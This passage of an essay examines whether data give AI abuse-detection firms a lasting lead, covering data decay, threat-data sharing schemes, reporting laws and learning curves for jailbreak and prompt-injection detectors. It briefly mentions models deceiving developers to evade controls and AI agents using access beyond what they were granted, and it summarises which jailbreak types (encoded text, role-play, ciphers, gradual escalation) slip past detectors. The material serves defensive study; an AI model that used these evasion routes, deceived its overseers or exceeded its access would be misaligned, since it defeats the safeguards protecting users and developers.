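With the same flow as the established company, the newcomer has about 94% more reducible error after one month, but only 9% more after a year and 2% more after two. The archive therefore gives the established company an advantage for several months and very little after that. If the newcomer has only a tenth of the flow, its reducible error never falls below about twice the established company's.

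How quickly the lead shrinks depends on the half-life of the records. If records lost half their value every month, the newcomer with the same flow would be within 9% of the incumbent after two months. If the half-life were six years, the newcomer would need twelve years to get that close, and the archive would matter for as long as most companies plan ahead.

The example uses a fixed half-life to keep the arithmetic simple, but Valavi and colleagues reject this way of discounting data. If every old record kept a fixed fraction of its value, an unlimited archive would be worth an unlimited amount of fresh data, which contradicts their proof. The discount has to depend on the dataset's size as well as its age, and larger datasets must lose a greater share of their value. Valavi and colleagues' 2021 half-life estimates avoid the problem by comparing datasets of the same size, 100MB. A company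 that measured a half-life on a small sample and applied it to a huge archive would overestimate the archive's value, so the newcomer in the example might catch up sooner than the table suggests.

Bhutani, Ordonez and Veldkamp (2025), in *The Missing Value of Data*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference, reach the same conclusion about size by another route. They study US public companies between 2003 and 2022 and infer how much data each has from the accuracy of its revenue forecasts. They name diminishing returns and depreciation as two forces that are "leveling the data playing field". In their model, depreciation follows this formula:

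- share of data lost in a year = 1 − 1 ÷ (ρ² + σ²Ω)

Ω is the company's stock of data, ρ measures how strongly conditions persist from one year to the next, and σ² measures how much they shift unpredictably. With the paper's estimates, the formula implies that the median company loses about 75% of its stock in a year and a company with twice as much data loses about 86%.

The reason is that change removes more precision from a precise forecast than from a rough one. If a quantity moves by about five units, a company that knew it to within one unit loses nearly all of that precision, while a company that knew it only to within 20 loses very little. Bhutani and colleagues also find that most of the median company's precision comes from new data rather than from what it has kept from earlier years.

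Despite these forces, size remained an advantage, and a company with 1% more revenue tended to have a squared forecast error about 0.4% smaller the following year. Revenue forecasting is also a distant proxy for abuse detection, partly because nobody deliberately makes revenue harder to predict. The paper is better evidence that large stocks of data can lose value quickly than of how quickly abuse-detection records lose value.

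### The advantage of a larger flow

Supporters of a lasting lead can accept most of this and reply that a large flow of data gives an incumbent an advantage. Valavi and colleagues (2021) prove that a larger flow can partly make up for decay, and note that companies can increase it by adding users. They warn regulators that this makes market dominance possible even in businesses where data expire quickly. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model has the same implication, since its leader needs only the most recent period's data to stay ahead.

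Rapid data decay therefore helps a newcomer compete with an old company that has stopped growing, but not with one that still sees ten times as many attacks. It may even hurt a small company, which can't make up for seeing fewer attacks by keeping records for longer.

The difference in flow matters less as detectors approach the error floor. Suppose no detector can get its error below 2%, and the larger company's reducible error is 1%. Its total error is 3%, and a company with a tenth of the flow has about 4%, a difference buyers might well notice. If the larger company's reducible error is only 0.1%, the totals are 2.1% and about 2.2%, and many buyers would probably choose on price.

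Suppose one company collects 1,000 labels a month and another 10,000, again with a six-month half-life. By Wu and Wei's formula, a probe on the largest Qwen2.5 model would have an error of about 0.07 for the first company and 0.06 for the second. On the smallest model, the errors would be about 0.33 and 0.20. Wu and Wei didn't study decay, so these figures only illustrate how their formula and the half-life interact. Collecting ten times as many labels could be decisive for companies that use small models but nearly irrelevant for those that use large ones.

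A company with heavy traffic may also have few labels, because someone still has to work out which requests were harmful. Casado and Lauten point out that keeping a collection of data fresh takes more work as it grows. A small company that labels its traffic carefully might get more out of it than a large company that labels only a tiny fraction. The small company could also get more data without gaining customers, by buying records or pooling its own with those of other companies.

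## The case for sharing threat data, and what sharing has achieved

People who think detection data do the most good when many defenders can use them point out that a company that shares a record still has it afterwards. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, call data nonrival, which means that any number of companies can use the same record at once. For example, a thousand companies can block the same phishing site. If the company that found the site tells nobody, the other 999 each have to find it for themselves, perhaps after their customers have lost money.

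### Why one record can protect many companies

In Jones and Tonetti's model, each firm's output depends on its workers and its data:

- output = labour × data^η

The exponent η is between 0 and 1, so each extra record adds less than the one before. Sharing can still add a great deal, because it increases the data available to every firm at once. Suppose η is 0.3 and ten firms of the same size each hold different records that are equally useful to all of them. Pooling gives each firm ten times as much data and roughly doubles its output. Diminishing returns may even strengthen the case for sharing, since a leader's latest million records might barely improve its own detector, while a newcomer with only a thousand could learn a lot from them.

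Firms in the model still hold data back, because a competitor could use it to replace them. This risk rises with the square of the fraction of its data that a firm shares, so sharing a tenth of the data creates a hundredth of the risk of sharing all of it. A firm may therefore be willing to share some records but not all. Jones and Tonetti suggest giving consumers the rights to their own data, so that they can sell it to many firms. This remedy is hard to apply to records of attacks, because the attacker produced the data.

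How much defenders gain from pooling threat data depends on how much the attacks they see overlap. Suppose ten companies each see 10% of all attacks. Pooling adds nothing if they all see the same attacks, but it covers every attack if each company sees a different tenth. If each company has an independent 10% chance of seeing any given attack, the pool covers about 65% of them.

### Reasons to keep records private

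A company that receives its rivals' records can spend less on finding attacks itself. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled this in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* and found that firms that share information spend less on security, but that security can still improve because each firm gets more from what it spends. Without some incentive to contribute, however, each firm prefers to take the others' information and withhold its own.

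Shared records can also leak. An attacker who sees their domain on a blocklist knows to register another one. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues note in *A different cup of TI?* (2020) that vendors of threat data usually vet their customers, partly so that attackers can't easily learn what the vendor has detected. A sharing group faces the same trade-off, because each new member can contribute records but could also leak them.

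Sharing can also harm the company that shares or its users. Suspicious conversations can contain private information. If an account is mislabelled, its owner could be locked out of several services instead of one. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in half a year, which suggests that this would happen fairly often if companies simply copied each other's bans. A company that describes its own failure may also give a regulator or a plaintiff evidence against it. In *Thoughts*, an account of a US government exercise on AI incidents, Lucas suggests that companies may have enough channels for sharing but think the risks outweigh the benefits. He adds that a broad sharing group could include a company's customers, competitors and suppliers.

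Hagiu and Wright identify another problem. If companies expect a regulator to make the incumbent share its data, an entrant will soon get that data anyway. It then has less reason to sell below cost to win customers, so the incumbent can charge more.

Whether customers lose overall depends on how good the entrant's product is. In the earlier example, each year of customers added $1 of value, up to $4, and next year's dollar was worth 90 cents. Suppose the incumbent has already learned all it can, the entrant has no data, and both know that the incumbent must hand over its data after one year. By Hagiu and Wright's formulas, the result depends on how much more the entrant's product is worth before any learning:

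- less than about 87 cents more: customers gain from compulsory sharing
- between about 87 cents and $4 more: customers lose
- more than $4: sharing makes no difference to customers

Customers lose over a wide range, but the losses are small compared with the gains. If the entrant's product is worth 50 cents more, sharing makes each customer $3.50 better off in every year after the first. If it is worth $2 more, each customer loses $2 in the first year and nothing after that. But the firms in this model collect data simply by serving customers. Security companies also spend money looking for attacks, and compulsory sharing might lead them to spend less.

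### How little two paid feeds had in common

Bouwman and colleagues tested how much defenders' views of threats overlap. Vendors' licences forbid customers to share threat data with outsiders, so one researcher became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. The intern analysed the data on the premises and gave the rest of the team only aggregate results. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and included about 420,000 indicators and 7,300 reports. The two vendors used different names for the same attacker groups, so the researchers matched the names and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track.

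For these 22 groups, the average overlap was 2.8% for internet addresses, 4.0% for domains and 2.5% for file fingerprints. The group with the most overlap reached only 21% for internet addresses. The researchers chose methods that should, if anything, exaggerate the overlap. For example, they treated each indicator as valid for 360 days, whereas earlier researchers used 30.

This is evidence for pooling, because each vendor's customers were missing nearly everything the other vendor had found. But it is also evidence that private data are valuable, because each vendor could offer indicators that its main rival couldn't, and a buyer who wanted both had to pay twice. The researchers put the price of leading vendors' services at $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

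The overlap also gives a rough estimate of coverage, if the two vendors found indicators independently. In five months of 2018, 13% of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second vendor's feed, and 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's. The second vendor would then have seen about 13% of the indicators it was looking for, and the first about 1.3%. A customer with both feeds would see about 14%. These estimates are too low if the vendors watched different kinds of victims, and too high if both took indicators from the same public reports.

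The overlap may also be small because attackers use different addresses and files for each victim. In that case, a defender who receives another company's indicators may never encounter them, and sharing a description of the attacker's methods would probably help more. Bouwman and colleagues couldn't tell how much this explains, since nobody has a complete list of what the attackers used.

When both vendors did list the same indicator, the second typically published it more than a month after the first. This average comes from only 44 indicators, but the researchers found almost none that both vendors had published within a week. They quote a CrowdStrike director, Vincenzo Iozzo, as saying that an attacker caught on one machine has to scrap all of its infrastructure. The delays suggest that this may apply only to targets protected by the same vendor. An attacker detected by one vendor might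 still be able to use the same address against another vendor's customers for weeks.

The researchers also compared the paid feeds with four free ones. Less than 1% of the paid indicators appeared in any of the free feeds, so a company couldn't replace a paid subscription by collecting public lists. Groups of companies in the same industry may be a better substitute. In one of the study's 14 interviews with customers, a manager at an oil and gas company said its industry network often supplied information earlier than its paid vendors.

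Most of these customers weren't especially worried about the attacks their feeds missed. They preferred small, carefully checked feeds because these took up less of their analysts' time. A vendor could therefore do well with poor coverage, and if a sharing group sends its members every record it has, nobody might read them.

### Phishing companies that did not share

Researchers have estimated the cost of not sharing phishing data. Banks hire take-down companies to get fake copies of their websites removed. In 2008, these companies sold lists of phishing sites but didn't give them to one another, so a company might not know about a site that imitated its own client even if another company had found it.

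*The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared six months of lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two take-down companies. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, more than a third of the pages that imitated the two companies' client banks were unknown to the company responsible for removing them. The researchers' own summary, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that sites stayed online about five days longer if the responsible company never learned of them, and about two days longer on average if it learned of them later than somebody else did.

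The researchers estimated that the extra time put $326 million a year at risk. Clayton and Moore (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”?*, a set of slides, divide the cost between the two companies' clients over six months:

| | Company A's banks | Company B's banks |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk without sharing | $276 million | $32 million |
| Expected with sharing | $113 million | $28.5 million |
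| Reduction from sharing | $163 million | $3.5 million |

Company A's banks would have received about 98% of the benefit of sharing. Sharing would have helped Company B's competitor and done little for B's own clients, so B's refusal made commercial sense even though it exposed the public to more fraud. Clayton and Moore thought the imbalance might mean that B had a better list, but it might also mean that B had smaller clients, since companies missed a larger proportion of the sites that imitated big banks.

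The dollar figures come from a model the researchers called "rough and ready". The lack of sharing may not fully explain the longer lifetimes, because a site that is hard to find may also be hard to remove. A few very persistent sites also raised the averages. Among fake sites on free web hosting that the imitated company didn't know about, the mean lifetime was 115 hours, but half were gone within 29 hours. Sharing would probably have helped, but by less than the averages imply if the missed sites were unusually hard to remove.

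Eric Olson, a vice-president at the take-down company Cyveillance, objected in the comments on Light Blue Touchpaper that compulsory sharing would make protection worse. He argued that finding phishing sites takes expensive staff and technology, and that the best companies would leave the business if they had to give their results to weaker competitors. Olson had a commercial interest in keeping the lists private, but his objection follows directly from the free-rider problem.

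Moore replied in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* with a scheme that would pay companies for what they contribute. Each company would send its list of phishing sites to a trusted third party, which would immediately pass the combined list to all members. An auditor would later count the useful sites each company had received from the others. In Moore's example, company B finds 100 sites imitating company A's client that A had missed, and A finds 200 imitating B's client that B had missed. B then pays A a finder's fee for the difference of 100 sites.

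A company could try to avoid the fee by claiming that it had found the sites itself. Moore suggested planting a few fake addresses in the shared list to expose any company that claimed to have found them. Readers pointed out that a dishonest company could also create phishing sites in order to "find" them, or submit every web address it came across and hope that some were phishing sites. A commenter from PhishLabs, another security company, added that contracts with internet providers often forbid take-down companies from sharing the addresses, which a finder's fee wouldn't change.

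The researchers contrasted this with the antivirus industry, where competitors had shared samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s. Those companies still competed, so sharing raw samples doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to build a better detector. But Harvard Magazine reports that Moore failed to persuade the take-down companies to follow the antivirus companies' example.

### A volunteer community and its filter

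The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition had more than 4,000 members who were willing to share data, but much of what they contributed never reached the people who could have used it. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) followed this volunteer group in *Helping hands*. During the pandemic, the group published a free blocklist of malicious domains. It checked members' submissions automatically with VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security vendors' scanners. The high standard kept false positives low, but many submissions failed the check.

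As a result, most of the list came from sources the security industry already had. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the domains were related to COVID-19, and the rest were general abuse such as ordinary phishing. Existing detection systems had already detected 58.4% of all the domains when the group listed them.

However, they knew only 25.1% of the COVID-related domains. This is the best evidence in the study that pooling can find attacks that established companies miss, at least when volunteers concentrate on a new subject. But the figure covers only a small part of the list, and it doesn't measure how many people the list protected.

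The filter probably caused part of the problem. A domain that many scanners already flag passes the check easily, but one that a volunteer has just discovered may fail because no vendor has seen it yet. A sharing group that relies on existing detectors to confirm its records will tend to reject the ones that would add the most. People could review new submissions instead, but somebody would have to pay them or find enough volunteers, and the reviews would take time.

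### Losing access to a leader's data

Sharing can also affect how much data the recipient collects for itself. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese technology company whose search product suggests queries as people type. The company combined its own suggestions with those of a leading search engine. In an experiment involving more than two million people, it removed the search engine's suggestions for a random group of users for 108 days.

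Without the leader's suggestions, users clicked on suggested queries 4.6% less on average. The drop was between 8.1% and 9% in the first three weeks, but only 3.6% to 4.5% in the last three or four. The leader's help was valuable, but a short experiment would have made it look about twice as valuable as it was later.

The researchers think the company had been learning less from its own users while it relied on the leader. Without the outside suggestions, it collected more data of its own, and the loss shrank most for the queries where those data accumulated. They checked several other explanations, including users getting used to the change, but these didn't account for the pattern. They still describe the evidence for their own explanation as suggestive.

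Something similar could happen with detectors. If a company blocks everything on a shared list before its own detector examines the traffic, it will collect fewer records for improving that detector. It would then be poorly protected if the group broke up or the leader withdrew. The company can reduce this risk by running its detector on the blocked requests too and recording what the detector would have done. Search suggestions are a distant comparison in other respects, since nobody was trying to defeat the predictions.

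### What AI developers have agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members include the leading US developers. In March 2025, its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. What they share has to belong to one of three categories:

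- vulnerabilities and other weaknesses, such as jailbreaks or data that an attacker has planted in a training set
- threats to the models, such as information about likely attackers and the indicators they leave
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack

The agreement also limits members to nine uses of what they receive, all for safety or security. They can use it to improve detectors and safeguards, test models, plan for incidents, do safety research, and generate synthetic data to train a known weakness out of a model. These limits address the fear of replacement in Jones and Tonetti's model, because a member can't use a competitor's records to build a better commercial product under the agreement. Compliance may be hard to check, since an engineer who learns where a rival's model is weak can't easily forget it.

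None of the three categories includes the ordinary, harmless traffic that a developer needs to measure false positives. Sharing attack data could therefore reduce a large company's lead in catching abuse but leave much of its lead in avoiding false positives.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have a harmless or dangerous purpose. In May, it wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

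The Forum represents the companies involved, and neither document gives a figure to support this. It would help to know how many of the shared jailbreaks were new to the members that received them, which is roughly what Bouwman and colleagues measured for the volunteers' domains. It would also help to know how soon after one member's discovery the others had fixes, and how error rates changed. The Forum could publish averages of these without revealing the jailbreaks. For now, the agreement shows that competing AI developers are willing to exchange attack data, but not how much their detectors improved.

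Members have also used the Forum to protect their businesses. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which is often much cheaper than building an equally capable model from scratch. Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed its involvement, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. According to a person familiar with US officials' estimates, unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year.

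Sharing is easier to explain here than among the take-down companies. All three developers lose money if a competitor copies their models and undercuts them, so each has its own reason to help detect the copying. But a developer that discovers a jailbreak that works only on a rival's model loses little by keeping quiet.

### Proposals to share near misses and secret intelligence

The Forum's agreement started with a few of the largest developers. In August 2026, a much larger group proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the organisations that drafted the proposal. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 technology organisations according to Muncaster's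 *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in aviation report problems voluntarily and in confidence. SAFE would notify the organisations affected by an incident, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish advice. Where appropriate, it could also publish detection rules and tests for anyone to use. A company can share the lesson from an incident, or a rule for detecting it, and keep the underlying records, so CrowdStrike's part in drafting SAFE is consistent with its claim to have unique data.

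Muncaster quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects that "the highest value will come from near misses". When an AI agent uses access it shouldn't have, Krell argues, there may be no software flaw to patch and no fixed signature to look for. Other companies would need a description of what the agent did. SAFE might have passed on records such as OpenAI's early alerts about its agents, if staff had recognised that the alerts mattered.

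SAFE was still a draft open for comment in August, so it has no results to assess. In September, NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation so that no single vendor would steer it, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. This might reassure companies that don't want to send reports of their failures to a supplier or a competitor.

Neither scheme could easily handle secret government intelligence. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), a former US defence official proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and AI developers could exchange classified information, starting with biological risks. Developers would contribute suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and the models' answers, but not identifiable user logs. Intelligence agencies would tell developers how real weapons programmes and hostile groups operate.

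Sharing threat data could help most with attacks too rare for one developer to learn from. A developer that sees three alarming biology requests in a year may not be able to tell whether any came from a weapons programme. An intelligence agency might recognise a detail in one of them and give the developer a label it could not have obtained by collecting more traffic.

Hersman also describes obstacles to sharing. Security clearances are slow, and only US citizens could get them, so most of a developer's staff would never see the material. Export-control law can make it a crime to pass on information that might help someone build a weapon, and a developer unsure of the rules may find it safer to share nothing. She proposes legal protection for companies that share in good faith, and a ban on using their data to punish them.

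Companies also need to see that their reports are useful. Stephanie Crowe, the head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, says in GovCIO Media's *Public private threat sharing could give defenders an edge* that companies sometimes give the government information and never hear what it did with it. She says Australia has worked on giving better feedback and has passed legislation that lets the government use the information only for security.

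### Reporting laws

Mandatory incident reporting sends information to an authority after something has gone wrong, unlike a continuing exchange among defenders. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but an ordinary jailbreak wouldn't normally qualify.

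Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They usually have 15 days, but only ten if someone has died and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems.

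These laws can produce records that companies would never have volunteered, and a company can't free ride by staying silent about an incident it must report. But they do little to help other companies update their detectors. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027, so a developer that needs to block a new jailbreak this week would have to get the details elsewhere.

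Near misses are likely to fall below the legal thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit them better, and that very broad reporting duties would make serious incidents hard to find among minor ones. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they benefit from narrow rules. But a company that expects a regulator to investigate every early warning has a reason to keep those warnings out of a shared database.

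### Antitrust limits

Antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on, and regulators may be suspicious when the largest companies in an industry exchange information. Hersman names this as an obstacle to sharing among AI developers. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar problem in a 2014 joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats, which she cites as a precedent for well-designed sharing among AI companies. She also points to the legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a model.

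The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies exchange. A rival learns little about a company's prices or customers from the text of a jailbreak. Information about dangerous capabilities is more sensitive, because it could reveal what an unreleased model can do and when its developer plans to launch it. Hersman suggests that companies send anonymised data to a central body instead of directly to one another, which would make it harder to use the exchange to coordinate commercial decisions. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law.

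Sharing information about model copying is probably harder to defend than sharing jailbreaks, because the suspected accounts may belong to competitors. If three leading developers agreed to refuse the same customers, a company they turned away could accuse them of organising a boycott. The developers would be in a stronger position if they shared only the evidence and each decided for itself whether to block an account.

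## How much an extra example improves detection

To judge whether data gives a company a lasting lead, we first need to know how much the company gains from its next batch of records. Researchers have measured this gain more carefully for web search than for abuse detection. A search engine learns from the links that past users clicked, much as a detector learns from labelled requests, and regulators want to know whether Google's lead depends on having more of those clicks.

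### What more data do for a search engine

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated the returns to data from the internal logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They measured relevance by the click-through rate, or how often users click on a result, and followed new queries as searches accumulated. A query's click-through rate also drifts for reasons unrelated to data, so they counted only the changes that came from a different page reaching the top of the results. The relationship was close to logarithmic:

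- click-through rate ≈ a + b × log(number of past searches for the query)

Their estimates imply that doubling the number of past searches adds roughly half a percentage point, whether the number goes from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. One more search therefore adds hundreds of times as much for a query with 10 past searches as for one with 10,000.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that with Google's data, Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work "more speculative" than the rest. It relies on strong assumptions, and the figures for common queries are extrapolated because new queries seldom become very popular. They also found little sign that users respond to relevance. When they reversed the order of Bing's results for some users, they detected no significant change in how many kept using Bing.

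*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-controlled test with Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered 5,000 queries using twelve amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. Human assessors then rated the results for about 500 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

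| Queries, by popularity | Searches per query per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving at 100% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving at 100% |

Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's on popular queries but clearly worse on rare ones, which made up 74% of the traffic. More data would probably have helped there. The experiment can't show whether Cliqz would ever have caught up, because nobody could give it more data than it had.

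The way Klein and colleagues reduced the data may exaggerate the result for rare queries. They multiplied each link's past clicks by the chosen fraction and rounded down, so a link with ten clicks kept five at the 50% level, but a link with only one click lost it as soon as the data fell to 90%. If Cliqz had lost a random tenth of its data, most of those single clicks would have survived. Klein and colleagues expect their method to understate the value of data overall, because they didn't retrain the algorithm on the smaller datasets and their reductions added no random noise. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

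The two studies are compatible. Bing already had far more data than Cliqz, and its predicted gain of 1.3 points is an average over common and rare queries. On a logarithmic curve, a company with plenty of data gains little from another million searches spread over queries it has already seen many times, while a small company gains a lot from a few searches for each query it has hardly seen.

### Average gains and rare attacks

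The same thing could happen with a detector, and it would be even harder to see in the average. Suppose 0.5% of attacks are of a rare kind, and each does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary attack. Extra records raise detection of ordinary attacks from 98% to 98.1%, and of rare ones from 20% to 60%. The harm from missed attacks falls by half, even though overall detection rises only from 97.6% to 97.9%, which looks like diminishing returns.

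A benchmark that counts every attack equally would therefore miss most of the benefit. Klein and colleagues could see the benefit in search because rare queries make up most of the traffic. Rare attacks are a tiny part of a detector's traffic, so researchers would have to measure them separately.

Extra data may not help detect rare attacks as much as it helps answer rare searches, for two reasons. When somebody searches for an obscure local club, their click on the right page may give the search engine information it can't get any other way. A detector can often recognise a harmful request from its meaning, even if nobody has made that request before. Search engines also get their labels automatically, within seconds, from users' clicks, whereas a detector's owner may never find out that an unusual request was an attack.

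The leader may not have many rare examples either. Hagiu and Wright's point about minimum amounts of data applies here, since 30 records are an advantage over three if a detector needs a few dozen to learn the pattern, but not if it needs one or a thousand.

### Learning curves for AI safety detectors

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA measured a learning curve for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to explain whether an exchange was harmful before giving a verdict. They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases it catches. A perfect detector would score 1.

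| Training examples | Judging prompts | Judging responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.840 |
| Full training set | 0.846 | 0.836 | 0.841 |

Almost all the improvement came from the first 2,500 examples, but some of it may have come from longer training rather than more data. Llama scored 0.774 without any of this training and slightly lower after the standard five passes over 500 examples. Training on the same 500 examples for 50 passes raised the score to 0.828, as high as with 2,500 examples.

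The team also picked out examples that an already trained detector sometimes got wrong and trained on those a second time, which improved the score by about half a percent. The gain is small, but an operator with a lot of traffic could find many such borderline cases. These might matter more at the low false positive rates that real services need, and F1 on public benchmarks is a poor guide to performance at those rates.

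One study did measure detection at fixed false positive limits, and found that more data kept helping. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Anthropic's detector for chemical weapons requests on larger and larger parts of the training set, and report "substantial improvements in robustness" from the larger sets. A language model wrote those examples, so the result is evidence that more data improves detection, but not that having more customers does.

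A year later, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on about a quarter of their dataset and found that using more of it didn't help. The two results probably differ because the detectors were of different types. A linear probe can only combine features that the underlying model already computes, so it soon learns all it can. A fine-tuned language model has many more parameters to adjust and can keep learning from further examples.

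The variety of examples seems to matter more than their number. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) tested a detector for prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. Its accuracy fell from 100% when the test contained the same kinds of attack as the training data to 75.5% when the test mostly contained kinds left out of training. The detector caught only 18.2% of attacks disguised by encodings such as reversed text.

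Akhi then added 24 examples of two of the missing kinds of attack to a training set of 4,212. Accuracy on the part of the test that measured this change rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model came close to that gain. The attacks came from templates, so the 24 examples may have revealed the pattern behind all the others, and real attackers would be less repetitive. Still, a company with two dozen examples of the right kind could detect such attacks better than a rival with a million records of familiar ones.

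New attacks don't always cause such a collapse. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a similar test that left out one whole type of jailbreak at a time, such as role-playing as a character. The detector still ranked jailbreaks above harmless prompts very reliably, but it missed 8% of the attempts. Role-playing jailbreaks are at least written in ordinary language, while a detector trained without reversed text may not be able to process it at all.

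Record counts can be misleading for the same reason. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the published examples of one jailbreak family all made essentially the same harmful request, with a different string of characters at the end. To test whether detectors recognised the method or only the request, they had to build their own set of 850 distinct requests. A company that advertises millions of attack records may have many near-copies of far fewer attacks.

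Better algorithms change the value of data too, and Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, shows that the direction of the change depends on how much data a company has. In the simplest version of the model, a firm predicts an outcome from one observed feature. S is the share of the variation in the outcome that this feature can explain. After n examples, the firm has achieved this share of the improvement the feature allows:

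- share achieved = n ÷ (n + 1/S − 1)

This curve has the same shape as the one Wu and Wei measured for safety probes. The firm is halfway after nine examples if the feature explains 10% of the variation, and after 99 if it explains 1%.

A better algorithm in effect raises S. This makes each further example more valuable while examples are scarce, because the firm can learn more from each one, but less valuable once they are plentiful. By Rizzi's formula, the effect reverses at 171 examples when S is 10% and at about 19,700 when S is 1%. A rival can therefore make up for a small archive with a better model when the abuse is common and obvious. But if attacks are subtle or rare, a company with both a better model and more records could increase its lead, which the case for a lasting advantage requires.

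Nobody seems to have published the learning curve that would settle this. To produce it, a company would have to vary the number of real incidents in the training data, keep everything else fixed, as Cliqz did, and report the misses on rare attacks at a fixed low false positive rate. Nobody seems to have published curves that compare languages either. Sreedhar and colleagues used only English data, and Akhi's sample in other languages contained eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. Wu and Wei's six datasets come closest to comparing types of harm, but they are mostly generated examples.

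### A few examples of each new attack

If 24 examples can be enough, a company might be able to wait for a new attack, collect a few examples and update its detector, without needing an archive of past attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this idea on six jailbreak methods, including requests written in cipher and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. They gave the defender as few as one successful example of each method.

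A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers trained a detector on these imitations and on harmless prompts. Attacks of the same kind became more than 240 times less likely to succeed. Variants the detector hadn't seen, such as Morse code after it had trained on other ciphers, became more than 15 times less likely to succeed.

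The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the same detector on repeated copies of the original examples instead, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over familiar and unseen variants. With the full set of imitations, about 1.3% did. One real record therefore improved detection far more when a language model generated imitations of it, so a thousand similar real records would add little.

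Later work also needs little attack data, though it trains the protected model itself instead of a separate detector. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training on 25% to 50% of the available attack examples usually gave about the same protection as training on all of them. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence designed for even fewer examples, either 30 or 120, half of them harmless.

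A company still needs the first real example, and companies with more traffic will tend to get it sooner. But a company that has the example could give every other company most of the benefit by sharing a single prompt. The method therefore strengthens the argument for sharing as much as the argument that more traffic gives a company a lead.

Someone also has to notice that the attack succeeded. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company can identify harmful answers after sending them, for example with a slow automated check or a human reviewer. Waiting for an example is a poor plan when one successful attack could be catastrophic, and they recommend the approach mainly for failures that do limited damage.

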